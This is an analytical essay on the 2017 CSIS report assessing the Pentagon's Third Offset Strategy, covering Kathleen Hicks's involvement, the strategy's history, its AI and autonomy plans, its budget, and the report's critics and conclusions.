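# Kathleen Hicks and the 2017 CSIS Report "Assessing the Third Offset Strategy"

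## The Third Offset Strategy and the CSIS report on it

*Assessing the Third Offset Strategy*, published in March 2017 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, summarises a one-day conference that CSIS held on 28 October 2016. The conference was about the Third Offset Strategy, the Pentagon's effort to strengthen conventional deterrence of China and Russia, chiefly by putting artificial intelligence and autonomy into US forces. CSIS lists Andrew Hunter, Gabriel Coll and Kathleen Hicks on the report. Hicks, a former Pentagon official with a doctorate in political science, ran the think tank's International Security Program at the time. She was Deputy Secretary of Defense, the department's second-highest post, from 9 February 2021 to 20 January 2025, according to the Department of Defense's *Kathleen H. Hicks*. The report is worth reading now mainly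 because in that job she had to settle questions that the conference had only debated. In August 2023 she announced Replicator, an initiative to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months.

### The first two offsets

An offset strategy is a plan to cancel a rival's military advantage with a different kind of strength instead of matching it weapon for weapon. American officials count two before the one discussed at Hicks's conference. Both were meant to counter the Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies, which could put far larger armies into a European war than the United States and NATO could.

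In the early Cold War the Soviet Union had nearly three times as many conventional ground forces as the United States and its key allies, according to *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021), a study from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the Pentagon. President Eisenhower believed that tripling American forces in Europe would cripple the economy, and the European allies could not or would not make up the difference. His administration relied instead on nuclear weapons, for use both on the battlefield and against the Soviet Union. The threat of massive nuclear retaliation let the United States keep a smaller army in Europe. That threat became less credible as the Soviet Union built nuclear weapons that could survive an attack and strike back, because a president was then unlikely to start a nuclear war over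 anything less than a major invasion.

By the mid-1970s the Pentagon was looking for a way to stop a Soviet armoured assault with conventional weapons. The Arab-Israeli war of 1973 had alarmed its planners because the two sides fought with equipment much like that of the superpowers, and losses in armoured units reached 50 percent. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense from 1977, and William Perry, who ran research and engineering under him, backed precision-guided weapons, stealth and better sensors. Soviet generals planned to attack in waves, with a first echelon to break through the NATO line and more troops behind it to exploit the gap. Accurate long-range weapons could hit those follow-on forces before they reached the front. The US Army built its AirLand Battle doctrine of 1982 around this kind of fighting. Andrew Marshall, a Pentagon strategist, saw a further benefit, since the Soviet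 Union might strain its economy by trying to keep up.

This history proves less than the Pentagon officials who cited it suggested. Nobody in Eisenhower's administration spoke of a First Offset. Brown and a few others did talk of offsetting Soviet numbers, but the numbering of the offsets came mostly from people arguing for a third. The Warsaw Pact never invaded, so no one can say whether either plan would have worked. The nearest thing to a test came in 1991, when a US-led coalition defeated Iraq's army, the fourth-largest in the world, within six weeks. Sceptics reply that Iraq was much weaker than the opponent the Pentagon had designed the weapons to fight. Stephanie O'Sullivan, a senior intelligence official who helped to lead the third effort, told RAND's researchers that the story of the first two offsets was a "myth", and a useful one, because it encouraged people to think more freely.

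### Why planners thought the American lead was shrinking

Conventional deterrence means discouraging an attack by the prospect of defeat with non-nuclear forces. Robert Work, the Deputy Secretary of Defense from 2014 to 2017 and the main advocate of the Third Offset, insisted that conventional deterrence was the strategy's purpose and technology only the means. He repeated this at the CSIS conference, according to C4ISRNET's *How the third offset ensures conventional deterrence* (2016). In *An Interview with Robert O. Work* (Eliason, 2017), he described the aim more broadly as restoring the overall American deterrent position and so making a major war between large states less likely.

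Deterrence of this sort requires the United States to send forces far from home. A war over Taiwan or the Baltic states would take place close to China or Russia and an ocean away from most American forces, which would have to reach the region and then operate from a few bases and ships. Anti-access/area denial (A2/AD) is the Pentagon's term for the missiles, air defences and other weapons that can keep an opponent's forces out of a region or stop them operating there. A rival with enough of these weapons could keep American forces away by threatening heavy losses, even without a better army. In *Toward a New Offset Strategy*, an October 2014 report from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, Martinage identified the growing stocks of missiles as the urgent part of the problem. He proposed drawing on fields in which he thought the United States still led, including unmanned systems,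 long-range stealthy aircraft and undersea warfare.

By 2014, several developments had persuaded planners that the United States was losing its military lead. China had improved its air defences enough to threaten aircraft hundreds of miles from its coast. In early 2011 it tested a stealth fighter, the J-20, while the US defence secretary, Robert Gates, was visiting Beijing. China and Russia had both acquired the kind of accurate guided weapons that the Second Offset had relied on. They had also built battle networks, which link sensors, command systems, weapons and supply so that a force can find, choose and strike targets across a theatre. American forces, meanwhile, had spent more than a decade on counterinsurgency in Afghanistan and Iraq, and Gates had cancelled the Army's largest modernisation programme in 2009.

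Another worry was where new technology came from. During the Cold War, the government paid for much of the research that mattered to its weapons and could restrict exports of the results. The Congressional Research Service's *What Next for the Third Offset Strategy?* (2017) explains that by the 2010s, commercial companies with customers and suppliers all over the world had taken the lead in research. The Pentagon could no longer assume that it would get a new technology first, or that it could keep a rival from buying it.

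Gentile and colleagues describe the shrinking lead as a perception among defence planners, and they did not check it against the intelligence assessments of the time. Not everyone in the government shared the planners' conclusion. According to Work, the Obama White House refused to the end to let officials call China a potential adversary, because it wanted friendlier relations with Beijing. But Greg Grant, one of Work's aides, recalled that around 2014 all the combatant commands, especially Pacific Command, were saying they lacked the basic tools to fight China. Russia's seizure of Crimea in the spring of 2014 made it easier to talk about great-power rivalry in Washington.

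### The launch in November 2014

Work had been making this argument before he had the authority to act on it. He served 27 years in the Marine Corps, mostly as an artillery officer, and then worked at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, the think tank that later published Martinage's report. There he became familiar with a series of wargames against an imagined opponent modelled on a rising China. He became Under Secretary of the Navy in 2009 and, according to Hasik in the military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, traced his interest in an offset strategy to 2012, while he held that job. In 2013 he became chief executive of another think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). He took the name from a January 2014 talk in which Paul Kaminski, a leading figure in the development of stealth, described nuclear weapons and then precision technology as two uses of one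 "offset strategy". Work watched a recording, consulted Kaminski and Perry, and had the outline of a third by the time he became deputy secretary on 1 May 2014.

Secretary of Defense Chuck Hagel made the plan public on 15 November 2014. He signed a memorandum that set up the Defense Innovation Initiative, a department-wide search for ways to "sustain and advance our military superiority", as quoted in AIP's *Defense Secretary Hagel Launches Defense Innovative Initiative* (2014). The same day he told an audience in California that he expected the initiative to grow into a "game-changing" offset strategy and to claim a larger part of the budget as it matured, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hagel Unveils Defense Innovation Initiative*. He put Work in charge of the initiative, as head of a new Advanced Capabilities and Deterrence Panel of senior officials.

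President Obama announced Hagel's resignation nine days after the speech. Commentators already treated the plan as Work's. Roll Call's *Innovation Drives Expected at Pentagon* (2014) relayed the view that it was his "brainchild" and that Hagel deserved credit mainly for giving his deputy political cover. The credit to Hagel came from Ben FitzGerald of CNAS, which Work had just left. In *Press Note*, FitzGerald and Brimley (2014) disclosed the connection when they wrote that the initiative had been in the making since Work's confirmation. Shawn Brimley had also co-written a report on robotic warfare with Work that January, so the two were well informed but hardly detached. The RAND history also gives Work the leading role, but describes him as far from the sole author of the ideas.

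Ashton Carter, who succeeded Hagel in February 2015, continued the effort and kept Work in charge of it. When CSIS held its conference twenty months later, the secretary and deputy secretary were both committed to the programme, but the president who had appointed them had less than three months left in office.

### The conference of 28 October 2016

The event ran from 8:00 a.m. to 3:30 p.m. Its agenda, CSIS's *Assessing the Third Offset Strategy* (2016), has the same title as the later report and lists 25 speakers. Hicks moderated the opening session, "Defining the Offset Strategy", with a panel of Work, O'Sullivan and General Paul Selva, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. These three officials led the Advanced Capabilities and Deterrence Panel. In the keynote address that followed, Carter (2016) thanked CSIS for hosting and praised Work and Selva for their leadership of the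 Third Offset.

The audience then split between parallel sessions. One, "Offset for What?", dealt with the strategic purpose of the Third Offset. Its speakers were scholars and analysts from outside the government, including the war historian Lawrence Freedman of King's College London and Barry Posen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, although the moderator, James Baker, directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. Hunter moderated the session on industry. His panel included the chief executive of Boeing's defence business, the head of the robotics company Roboteam, the director of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and Frank Kendall, the department's chief weapons buyer.

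In the afternoon, a Norwegian minister, a British general and a former Australian national security adviser discussed allies with the Under Secretary of the Navy. In a parallel session, a retired Marine general and serving officers from the Army, Navy and Air Force discussed operational problems "from cyber to sub-surface". The closing panel included Will Roper, whose Strategic Capabilities Office found new uses for existing weapons, and Peter W. Singer, a writer on future war at the think tank New America.

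The group was varied but weighted towards the American government. At least eleven of the 25 were serving American officials or officers, ten of them from the Defense Department. The department also sponsored the conference and sent the leaders of the Third Offset to open it, which gave it considerable influence over where the discussion began, even if it never touched the resulting text. But CSIS left room for disagreement, and a panel of outside strategists asked to say what an offset is for was bound to produce some.

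The sponsor had new leaders by the time the report appeared in March 2017. Donald Trump won the presidential election eleven days after the conference. In the weeks that followed, The Cipher Brief's *Agility and Innovation in the Third Offset Strategy* called the future of the Pentagon's innovation projects unclear and quoted a researcher from Hunter's group at CSIS on the "upheaval" that a new administration would bring. James Mattis replaced Carter in January. He kept Work, the strategy's chief advocate, until July, and Hasik reads this as a sign that Mattis rather liked the idea. But the Congressional Research Service noted in December 2017 that Mattis spoke about innovation without using the language of the Third Offset.

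### Hicks, Hunter and the authorship of the report

Both moderators already knew the subject. Hicks had worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense from 1993 until the mid-2000s, and after a first spell at CSIS she returned to the Pentagon from 2009 to July 2013. In those years, according to the World Economic Forum's *Kathleen Hicks*, she led the development of the 2010 Quadrennial Defense Review, the department's periodic statement of strategy, and of the 2012 Defense Strategic Guidance. She rose to principal deputy under secretary for policy before going back to CSIS. The 2010 review addressed the problem behind the Third Offset four years before Hagel announced the strategy. It contained orders to the Navy and Air Force to prepare for Chinese A2/AD weapons by expanding long-range strike and making forward bases more resilient, among other steps.

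Hunter's background was in defense acquisition. He spent 17 years as a congressional aide, the last six on the staff of the House Armed Services Committee, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Andrew P. Hunter*. He then moved to the Pentagon, where he was chief of staff to the head of acquisition and directed the Joint Rapid Acquisition Cell from 2012 to 2014. At CSIS he ran the Defense-Industrial Initiatives Group. He also returned to government under President Biden, serving as the Air Force's head of acquisition from February 2022 to January 2025, according to CSIS's *Andrew P. Hunter*.

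It is unclear who wrote the report, because CSIS lists Hunter, Coll and Hicks without specifying their roles. The conference agenda shows that Hicks and Hunter each moderated a session, but this does not establish that Hicks wrote the report or any particular part of it. Hunter and colleagues present the text as a summary of the "discussions and analysis" at the conference, so a given passage may reflect a panellist's view or the CSIS staff's later interpretation. Press coverage gives little indication of Hicks's own opinions. USNI News' *Officials* (2016), a same-day account of the session she moderated, quotes Work, Selva and O'Sullivan but not Hicks.

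The report is still good evidence of what Hicks had heard about the Third Offset. By the spring of 2017, the people in charge of it had explained it to her in person, and her own programme had hosted debate about it. The report is weaker evidence of what she believed, though a think tank does not usually put a senior director's name on conclusions she rejects. The criticisms probably deserve more weight than the praise, because criticising a sponsor's programme is riskier than praising it.

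Similarities between the report and what Hicks did as deputy secretary also do not prove that she drew on it. Many of the same ideas went into the National Defense Strategy that Mattis issued in 2018, and by 2021 defence officials of both parties widely shared them.

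## The Pentagon's case for the Third Offset, and the objections

Work based his case on the claim, made to the opening panel, that Chinese and Russian battle networks were "approaching parity" with the American one, according to European-Security's *Deputy Secretary*, a reprint of the Pentagon's own news report. USNI News reported a stronger claim, that the two countries had already reached parity in areas from sensors to logistics. The weaker claim fits his argument better because he spoke of extending an American advantage, which assumes that one remained. He wanted that advantage at the operational level of war, the level of whole campaigns, where he thought it did most to support conventional deterrence.

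### The four grids of a battle network

Work described a battle network as four connected grids. The sensor grid observes the theatre. The command grid interprets the observations and offers a commander a range of responses. The effects grid carries out the chosen response, such as a missile strike or electronic jamming. The logistics and support grid keeps everything running.

The idea of a battle network is older than computers. In *Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*, an April 2016 speech in Brussels, Work called Britain's air defences during the Blitz arguably the first modern battle network. Radar and lookouts were its sensors. Staff in underground command posts, connected by telephone, worked out where to mass fighters against the German bombers. Spitfires, Hurricanes, anti-aircraft guns and barrage balloons supplied the effects. He left logistics out of this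 account, though the fighters depended on fuel and ammunition.

The Pentagon planned to put AI and autonomy into all four grids. But China and Russia had also invested heavily in disrupting American networks through cyberattacks, electronic warfare and anti-satellite weapons. Work told the conference that he expected the network to break down under attack, so troops had to train to fight with limited communications. This is in tension with part of the plan, because software that combines data from a whole theatre loses much of its value once the links fail, although a weapon that can steer itself becomes more useful.

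AI might save time in finding and attacking mobile targets. Suppose a truck-mounted missile launcher leaves its shelter, fires at an air base and drives away. A satellite may photograph it, but the picture is useless until someone notices the truck among thousands of images. Software that recognises launchers could flag it at once. Staff in the command grid then have to confirm what it is, find out which units are within range and choose a weapon. A machine could check the picture against radar and radio data and give the commander a ranked list of options. In his interview with Eliason, Work described machines that pass information to each other through common data standards while a person watches and steps in to decide.

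In the effects grid, much of the delay is flight time. A subsonic cruise missile takes more than an hour to fly 1,000 kilometres, while a weapon travelling at five times the speed of sound takes about ten minutes. If the truck moves in the meantime, a missile with its own seeker might still find it. AI in the logistics grid would do little for this strike, but it could speed up the next one by sending replacement missiles before the unit asks for them.

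Pellerin (2016), in *Advanced Tech, New Operational Constructs Underlie Third Offset Strategy*, reports that Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, wanted American forces to operate from farther away, where weapons built to defeat them would be less effective. He also wanted to rely less on a few expensive assets and more on dispersed forces that are harder to target.

Work predicted a "step increase" in performance but had no test results to support this. A study of autonomy by the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, had encouraged him. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Reagan Defense Forum*, the transcript of a November 2015 interview, he summed up the board members' view of AI as "we can't prove it, but we believe we are at an inflection point".

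### Work's five elements

When asked at the conference how the Third Offset fitted into wider defence strategy, Work listed five things the department meant to add to the grids.

Autonomous learning systems would find patterns in more data than people can read, and respond to attacks too fast for people to handle. In the Brussels speech, Work described an algorithm he had seen in Silicon Valley that searched millions of social media posts and put together a trail of pictures about the destruction of Flight MH17 over Ukraine. The pictures showed a Russian missile battery near the scene, a contrail rising from the same spot, and the battery on its way back to Russia.

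Human-machine collaboration meant machines helping people make better and faster decisions. Work's favourite example was the F-35 fighter, which combines data from its sensors and displays the result in the pilot's helmet. He also cited a 2005 chess tournament in which two amateurs with three personal computers beat grandmasters and supercomputers. Google's AlphaGo, which he mentioned in his Brussels speech, fit the idea less well because it had just beaten a Go grandmaster in four games out of five without a human partner.

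Work listed exoskeletons, wearable electronics and combat apps as examples of assisted human operations. Arati Prabhakar, the director of the research agency DARPA, described a project at the conference that fits this category, although she did not use the term. Troops calling for air strikes close to their own positions had relied on paper maps and voice radio. DARPA started with commercial tablets that cost a couple of hundred dollars, added encryption and a connection to military radios, and worked out new procedures with the troops. Air support became faster and more precise.

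Human-machine combat teaming pairs crewed and uncrewed systems in a fight. Carter's keynote mentioned Navy work on undersea drones, which can operate in water too shallow for crewed submarines. A submarine could stay in deep water and send drones towards an enemy port.

The last element covered network-enabled autonomous weapons and high-speed weapons, including hypersonic missiles, lasers and electromagnetic rail guns. The department had developed a new projectile for the rail gun and was surprised to find that an existing conventional gun could fire it. Work told Eliason that this opened up a new set of options, which did not have to wait for the rail gun.

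### Human control over lethal force

Because the list included autonomous weapons, the speakers had to say who would decide to kill. In *Secretary of Defense Speech*, Carter (2016) promised that a human being would "always" be involved in decisions about the use of force. He said he was repeating the point because the question kept coming up.

Work allowed exceptions for cyber defence, electronic warfare and probably missile defence. He told Eliason that attacks in these areas may come too fast for a person to react, so commanders might delegate the decision to a machine. In Brussels he gave the example of sixty missiles arriving at once. He expected people always to make the decisions in offensive action, though he suggested revisiting the question in thirty years.

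These promises left open how much of the decision a person would make. Carter's wording would cover both an officer who approves each target and one who launches a weapon and lets it choose among targets in an area. The speakers also promoted AI for its speed, and human approval may be the slowest step once machines do the rest. Work thought an authoritarian state might take people out of the process, because its leaders could see anyone with the authority to decide as an obstacle to their plans. He preferred to keep a person in charge and argued that people working with learning machines would make better decisions. This was plausible in 2016, but he had not shown it to be true in combat.

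### Why the speakers said technology was not enough

Every rival could buy much of the same equipment. Prabhakar warned that if the United States used off-the-shelf technology against an adversary, the adversary would "hurl that right back at us". She wanted to combine commercial products with specialised and classified military components. Equipment was also only part of the answer, since handing a soldier one of her tablets would have changed little without new procedures.

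General Selva called the Third Offset a question, not an answer, and described a way to work on it. Officers begin with an operational concept, a description of how forces will fight with given equipment to solve a given military problem. They try it in a wargame, where a poor idea does little harm, and then in an exercise with real units. What works goes into doctrine, the military's written guidance on how to fight, and then to the rest of the force and to allies. Work described the process to Eliason as a loop, with each exercise leading to refinements and further tests. He cited a Marine Corps experiment with AI that needed $2.1 million when the Marines could find only $1 million. A new incentive fund was meant to help in such cases.

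According to Gentile and colleagues, Selva said in 2017 that the department had not recorded most of its wargame results for general use. He and Work moved some of the services' wargaming money into a central account and required anyone who wanted a grant to share preliminary findings. By the time of the Eliason interview, a classified archive held results from more than 250 games.

Carter told the conference that new technology and new ways of operating were necessary but would not succeed in a slow organisation that let good ideas die. He announced plans to recruit more computer scientists, run prize competitions in machine learning and appoint a chief innovation officer. He admitted that he did not know which technology would produce the next offset, or whether the result would look like an offset at all. The department was therefore "seeding" many investments to see which ones grew.

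Some officials whom Gentile and colleagues interviewed recalled that the armed services strongly resisted the Third Offset because they feared that money for new technology would mean fewer brigades, squadrons and ships. A former Navy official, however, said the Navy accepted the argument for it but still had to pay for its existing fleet.

### How much money the Pentagon committed

Great Satan's Girlfriend's blog post *Third Offset Strategy* (2016) gives the figure of $18 billion over five years, with more than $3.5 billion of it in 2017. This figure is hard to confirm because the 2017 budget request had no line for the Third Offset, and officials gave other numbers. According to Duck of Minerva's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of High-Tech War* (2015), Work said the department was seeking $12 billion to $15 billion in its 2017 budget. He later told Eliason that the department had "probably"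 put about $25 billion into demonstrations and new capabilities in fiscal years 2016 to 2018. These totals cover different periods and probably different sets of projects.

By any of these counts, the Third Offset was a small part of a defence programme worth about $600 billion a year. The five-year figure is 0.6 percent of that programme, and Work's three-year figure is about 1.4 percent. The $72 billion Carter mentioned at the conference was the request for all military research and development, most of which had no special connection with the strategy.

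### Was it a slogan to justify spending?

Korb argued in *The third offset strategy* that the name was a misleading slogan. He thought the United States would keep its lead without a new offset, and that the Pentagon was using the idea as an excuse to raise defence spending.

Shawn Brimley and Loren DeJonge Schulman of CNAS defended the strategy in *Sustaining the Third Offset Strategy in the Next Administration*, published in War on the Rocks, by pointing to the 2017 budget. It included nearly $500 million for more precision munitions, an anti-ship role for the Navy's SM-6 air-defence missile, and a longer version of the Virginia-class submarine with 40 vertical launch tubes instead of 12. Brimley was Work's former co-author and not a neutral judge, but the programmes they cited were real.

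The budget figures count against the charge that the Third Offset was an excuse for spending. The Congressional Research Service calculated that Carter's research request was 2.8 percent higher than the year before, and less than 1 percent higher after inflation. The complaint that the Third Offset was a slogan is harder to dismiss, because without a budget line, officials could attach the label to almost any advanced project, including ones the services would have bought anyway. Gentile and colleagues, for example, describe the Navy as already moving towards long-range missiles and unmanned vessels.

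### Were the priorities clear?

Critics whose views the Congressional Research Service summarised in 2017 said that the strategy pursued technology for its own sake, did not set priorities, and was a "one-size-fits-all" remedy for defence problems. Others thought that an outdated procurement system would hold back even good investments. *Reframing the Third Offset as a 21st-Century Model for Deterrence*, a War on the Rocks article by a foreign exchange officer at the Pentagon, argued that the department had failed to define the problem clearly.

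Carter replied, in effect, that the Pentagon was deliberately spreading its investments because nobody could yet tell which would succeed. That is a reasonable way to run research, but it gives the services little guidance on what to stop buying. Work made matters worse by calling the approach "totally transferable" from terrorism to war with a great power. Brimley and Schulman did better than the officials by defining the problem as how to fight when any plausible enemy has precision weapons. By that standard, they also found a gap, since there was no comparable investment in ground forces.

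### Would an advantage in AI last?

The most serious objection was to the choice of technology. Hasik (2018), in *Beyond the Third Offset*, doubted that AI and autonomy were areas of lasting American advantage, especially over China. Commercial companies did much of the best work, and China had access to the same global market. The Congressional Research Service reported that China attracted $77 billion in venture capital from 2014 to 2016, up from $12 billion from 2011 to 2013.

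Hasik went further and suggested that AI might favour the other side. An American expedition depends on ports, air bases, aircraft carriers and large stocks of supplies. If AI makes precision weapons better at hitting concentrated forces, and everyone acquires it, China could use it to offset American strengths. He compared this with HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship of 1906, which made all existing battleships obsolete, including Britain's own, and so gave Germany some hope of catching up.

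Work had conceded part of this before Hasik wrote. He told the conference that an advantage might last only five years, and in Brussels he described a world of "fast followers" in which the United States had to keep moving faster than its imitators. But he had said in 2015 that only a small part of the American force could fire guided munitions in the Gulf War, fifteen years after the Second Offset began. At that pace, a five-year advantage would end before most of the force was equipped to use it. Work put more trust in American troops and their ability to reorganise around new technology than in the technology itself, but Hasik saw little sign of the necessary changes in organisation and doctrine.

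His alternative was a distant blockade of China's sea trade, which would use geography to American advantage and need no technological leap. It is cheaper and more clearly feasible, but it works slowly. In Brussels, Work worried that China or Russia might achieve their aims before American forces could respond, and a blockade would not stop a quick seizure of territory. It would also do little against Russia in the Baltic states.

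### RAND's verdict and the 2018 National Defense Strategy

In 2021, Gentile and colleagues found it too early to say whether the Third Offset had offset Chinese and Russian capabilities, or ever would. They judged it a success in bringing the Pentagon closer to Silicon Valley and in shaping Mattis's 2018 National Defense Strategy.

The 2018 National Defense Strategy named competition between states, "not terrorism", as the main concern of American national security. It called China a strategic competitor, language that the Obama White House had resisted, and listed AI and autonomy among the most important technologies. Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon strategy official at the time, told RAND's researchers that the department could not have produced the strategy without the Third Offset.

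The evidence for this influence comes largely from people who took part in the effort, and Gentile and colleagues concede that they cannot prove a direct link, so the shift might have happened anyway. The Pentagon also had mixed success with Silicon Valley. It made its Defense Innovation Unit permanent in August 2018, but that spring Google employees had protested against the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage.

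Work's organisation did not last long after he left. His successor, Patrick Shanahan, chaired the Advanced Capabilities and Deterrence Panel only once, and it last met in the summer of 2018. Selva worried that the ideas were in the strategy document but not firmly established in the department, so the next secretary could drop them without meaning to.

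## What Hicks and her CSIS colleagues concluded

In CSIS's one-paragraph summary of the March 2017 report, Hunter and colleagues describe technological superiority as a foundation of American military dominance that rivals had begun to challenge, but they make no recommendations. The conclusions in this section come from two companion articles, not the report's full text. The main one, *What Will Replace the Third Offset*, appeared in Defense One the same month and offered advice to the new Trump administration. It refers to CSIS as "we", so it gives the think tank's view rather than a panellist's, but that does not establish that Hicks wrote it.

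The other article appeared in The Cipher Brief in late 2016, before there was a nominee for defence secretary. Jesse Ellman, a research fellow in Hunter's group at CSIS, almost certainly wrote it. In a separate Cipher Brief piece, Will Edwards attributes to Ellman a sentence that appears word for word in this article.

### The latest in a long line

CSIS judged the Third Offset to be "the latest in a long line of frameworks" that administrations of both parties had used to solve military problems through innovation. It listed as predecessors the Reconnaissance-Strike Complex, a Soviet term for sensors linked to precision weapons, and the Revolution in Military Affairs, the 1990s idea that computers and guided weapons were changing the nature of war. It also listed Transformation, Donald Rumsfeld's programme to remake the armed forces in the 2000s, and Air-Sea Battle, a more recent plan for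 the Air Force and Navy to fight together. The list includes A2/AD as well, although that is the name of a threat and not of a plan to meet it. CSIS acknowledged that these ideas differed in purpose and scope, but they all aimed to give the United States an advantage based at least partly on technology.

This comparison is less flattering than the one the Pentagon had chosen. A defender of the Third Offset told Small Wars Journal (2025) that the Pentagon referred to the Cold War deliberately, because that was when it had last rallied against a specific adversary. Four years after the CSIS report, Gentile and colleagues also compared the Third Offset with the enthusiasms of the 1990s and early 2000s. They thought it had achieved little more than those had in new weapons, but they rated its influence on strategy more highly.

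CSIS did not mind whether Trump's officials kept the name "Third Offset", but it wanted them to have a framework. It said a public statement of what the military needs could reassure allies, deter rivals and encourage inventors to propose bold ideas. The last benefit is the most plausible, since companies need to know what the problem is before they can solve it. CSIS gave no example of a framework that had deterred anyone by itself. It added that innovators would watch the budget to see whether the organisations doing the new work received any money.

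### State the military problem clearly

The article draws four lessons from this history. The first is that innovation efforts do best when the military clearly describes what it needs to be able to do. The counterexample is transformation, a word that appears 89 times in the 2001 Quadrennial Defense Review, in connection with almost every part of the department's operations and administration. The term was too broad to rule anything out, and Pentagon bosses would tell their staff to "sprinkle some transformation" on ideas they wanted senior leaders to fund.

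CSIS preferred Air-Sea Battle. The Pentagon had described it as a way for air and naval forces to combine their capabilities in all domains of war against growing threats to American freedom of action. That description covers a missile that helps ships and aircraft get past coastal defences, but an official could use it to reject a new payroll system, which might well have counted as Transformation. Still, it does not specify an enemy or a place. CSIS was also not entirely neutral, because the 2010 defence review that Hicks led had given the Navy and Air Force much the same task.

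"Assessing the Third Offset Strategy" says the Third Offset began like Transformation but improved. The Pentagon first presented it as a department-wide search for ways to preserve American military dominance. By the October conference, Work was describing its focus as conventional deterrence of adversaries with advanced battle networks. CSIS thought this focus gave everyone a shared understanding of the problem and served as a warning to rivals that the United States would close the gaps.

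That was probably too generous. In his interview with Eliason, which NDU Press (2017) published three months after the conference, Work did identify a concrete difficulty. Most American combat power is in the United States, so an enemy that attacked a neighbour would begin with more forces in place and more time to use them. But he also said that American forces should win any conventional confrontation "regardless of the opponent", which covers far more than China and Russia. The planners of the Second Offset had worked on a much narrower problem, the second wave of a Soviet armoured attack. Some of the vagueness may have been intentional. The interviewee in Small Wars Journal said that the Third Offset was never supposed to be a military strategy and was meant to push the department into "thinking big".

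### Leave room for other problems

CSIS thought that Air-Sea Battle, A2/AD and the Third Offset had all appeared to ignore the difficulties facing ground forces. It also saw a bias towards China in each of them, even where it was unstated, and planners with China in mind think first of ships, aircraft and missiles. After Russia seized Crimea, fought in the Donbass region of eastern Ukraine and intervened in Syria, it became hard to argue that only the Pacific mattered. CSIS also pointed to Russia's unconventional actions in Europe and the United States as evidence that deterrence takes more than military power.

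Congress had shown the same emphasis on air and sea from the beginning. The House Armed Services Committee's *The Role of Maritime and Air Power in DoD's Third Offset Strategy* (2015) records a hearing on 2 December 2014, seventeen days after Hagel announced the initiative, at which Hunter testified. The hearing is weak evidence about the Pentagon's own priorities, because the subcommittee responsible for seapower held it. Outside CSIS, Jensen (2016), in *Think Bigger*, likewise thought the strategy neglected irregular threats. Work had always named Russia alongside China, so the complaint applies better to what the Pentagon bought than to what he said.

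CSIS called this second lesson an "obvious corollary" of the first, but the two are in tension. A clear description of one problem is useful because it leaves other problems out. The article recommends having several frameworks, each tailored to a specific challenge, while keeping in mind the whole range of possible conflicts, including those that are not the leadership's current priority. The Pentagon could then have one clear statement about Chinese missiles and another about Russian armour near the Baltic states.

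In practice, the frameworks would compete for the same money and the attention of the same few senior officials, and CSIS did not suggest how to rank them or how much to spend on the less urgent ones. If the department kept adding frameworks, almost any proposal would fit one of them, just as almost any proposal had fit under Transformation.

### Treat concepts and exercises as seriously as equipment

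CSIS defended the Third Offset's leaders against the charge that they cared only about technology. It noted that, from early on, they had said new equipment must be combined with intelligence, skilled operational planning, and better training of individuals and units. Gentile and colleagues support this, and add that some leaders did not mind which technologies the department chose as long as each was linked to an operational concept.

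CSIS observed, however, that the Pentagon's best-known initiatives of recent years were mostly about equipment. People who developed concepts, redesigned organisations or ran experiments and full-scale exercises had to work much harder for money and senior leaders' attention. The article gives no budget figures to support this, but the Marine Corps' underfunded AI experiment is the kind of case it describes. Hasik was harsher, concluding that the Third Offset remained substantially a technology strategy, whatever officials said about it. Jensen saw too much attention to technology and no unifying concept.

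CSIS considered this neglect self-defeating because technology spreads so quickly. If the United States and China both buy the same commercial drone, the advantage goes to whichever side first works out how to use it, trains units to do so and changes its organisation to suit. CSIS believed that Americans could do this better than their rivals, but that the Pentagon was underfunding the activities that would make them better. This is a good argument for spending more on exercises, but it does not show that American forces adapt faster, and the criticism of Pentagon spending in the article is a reason to doubt that they do.

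### Build on American advantages

The last lesson is that the Pentagon should extend the advantages that are expensive for a rival to counter, as well as repair weaknesses. CSIS put alliances first among these advantages. It cited the many complaints that potential adversaries make about them, and argued that alliances complicate an enemy's planning more than almost anything else the United States does. A government that plans to attack one country has to consider which others will fight and which will let American aircraft use their bases, and building a better missile cannot remove that uncertainty.

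The conference had given allies their own session. Ellman reported in The Cipher Brief that Britain in particular was increasingly interested in joint work on innovation, and that the two governments were still looking for effective ways to share technology and operational concepts. The Defense One article praises alliances as a strength, but it does not discuss this difficulty or explain what the Pentagon should do with alliances in a programme about new technology.

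CSIS also named two military advantages. American forces can operate in several domains at once better than anyone else, and they can choose when to reveal a new capability. In the 1991 Gulf War they surprised Iraq with radar that detected moving vehicles and with bombs that penetrated bunkers. Surprise can conflict with deterrence, because a weapon that an enemy has never heard of cannot discourage an attack. The Pentagon would have to reveal enough to worry a rival without helping it prepare a defence. CSIS recognised this problem, calling it a "complex dynamic" of developing capabilities and sending signals, but gave no advice on what to reveal.

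### Progress and obstacles in late 2016

Ellman's article deals more with what the Pentagon had done so far. Ellman thought the most important achievement was that the armed services broadly agreed that unchallenged American superiority was over, although they still debated whether the Third Offset had the right solutions. This agreement mattered, in Ellman's view, because the main barrier to innovation was cultural. A new technology brings a new way of fighting, which threatens the one a service is organised around. But agreeing required no sacrifice from the services, and some officials whom RAND later interviewed remembered strong resistance once money was at stake.

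The services had also set up rapid capability offices to shorten the time between finding a useful technology and giving it to troops. Major General Walter Piatt, deputy director for operations at the Army's office, spoke at the conference. Ellman reported no deliveries from these offices, so they were at most a promising start.

In a more concrete project, the Strategic Capabilities Office was adapting the Army's existing ATacMS missile, built to hit targets on land, so that troops on shore could fire it at ships. An Army battery on an island could then threaten a fleet. This role in a war at sea partly answers the complaint that the Third Offset had left out ground forces.

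The Defense Innovation Unit, then called DIUx, had begun to overcome what Ellman called a rocky beginning. It had opened new offices and issued $36 million in contracts in the fourth quarter of 2016, probably the fiscal quarter that ended in September. This was real progress for a young office, but a full year at that rate would come to only $144 million, or 0.2 percent of the $72 billion that Carter had requested for the Pentagon's research and development.

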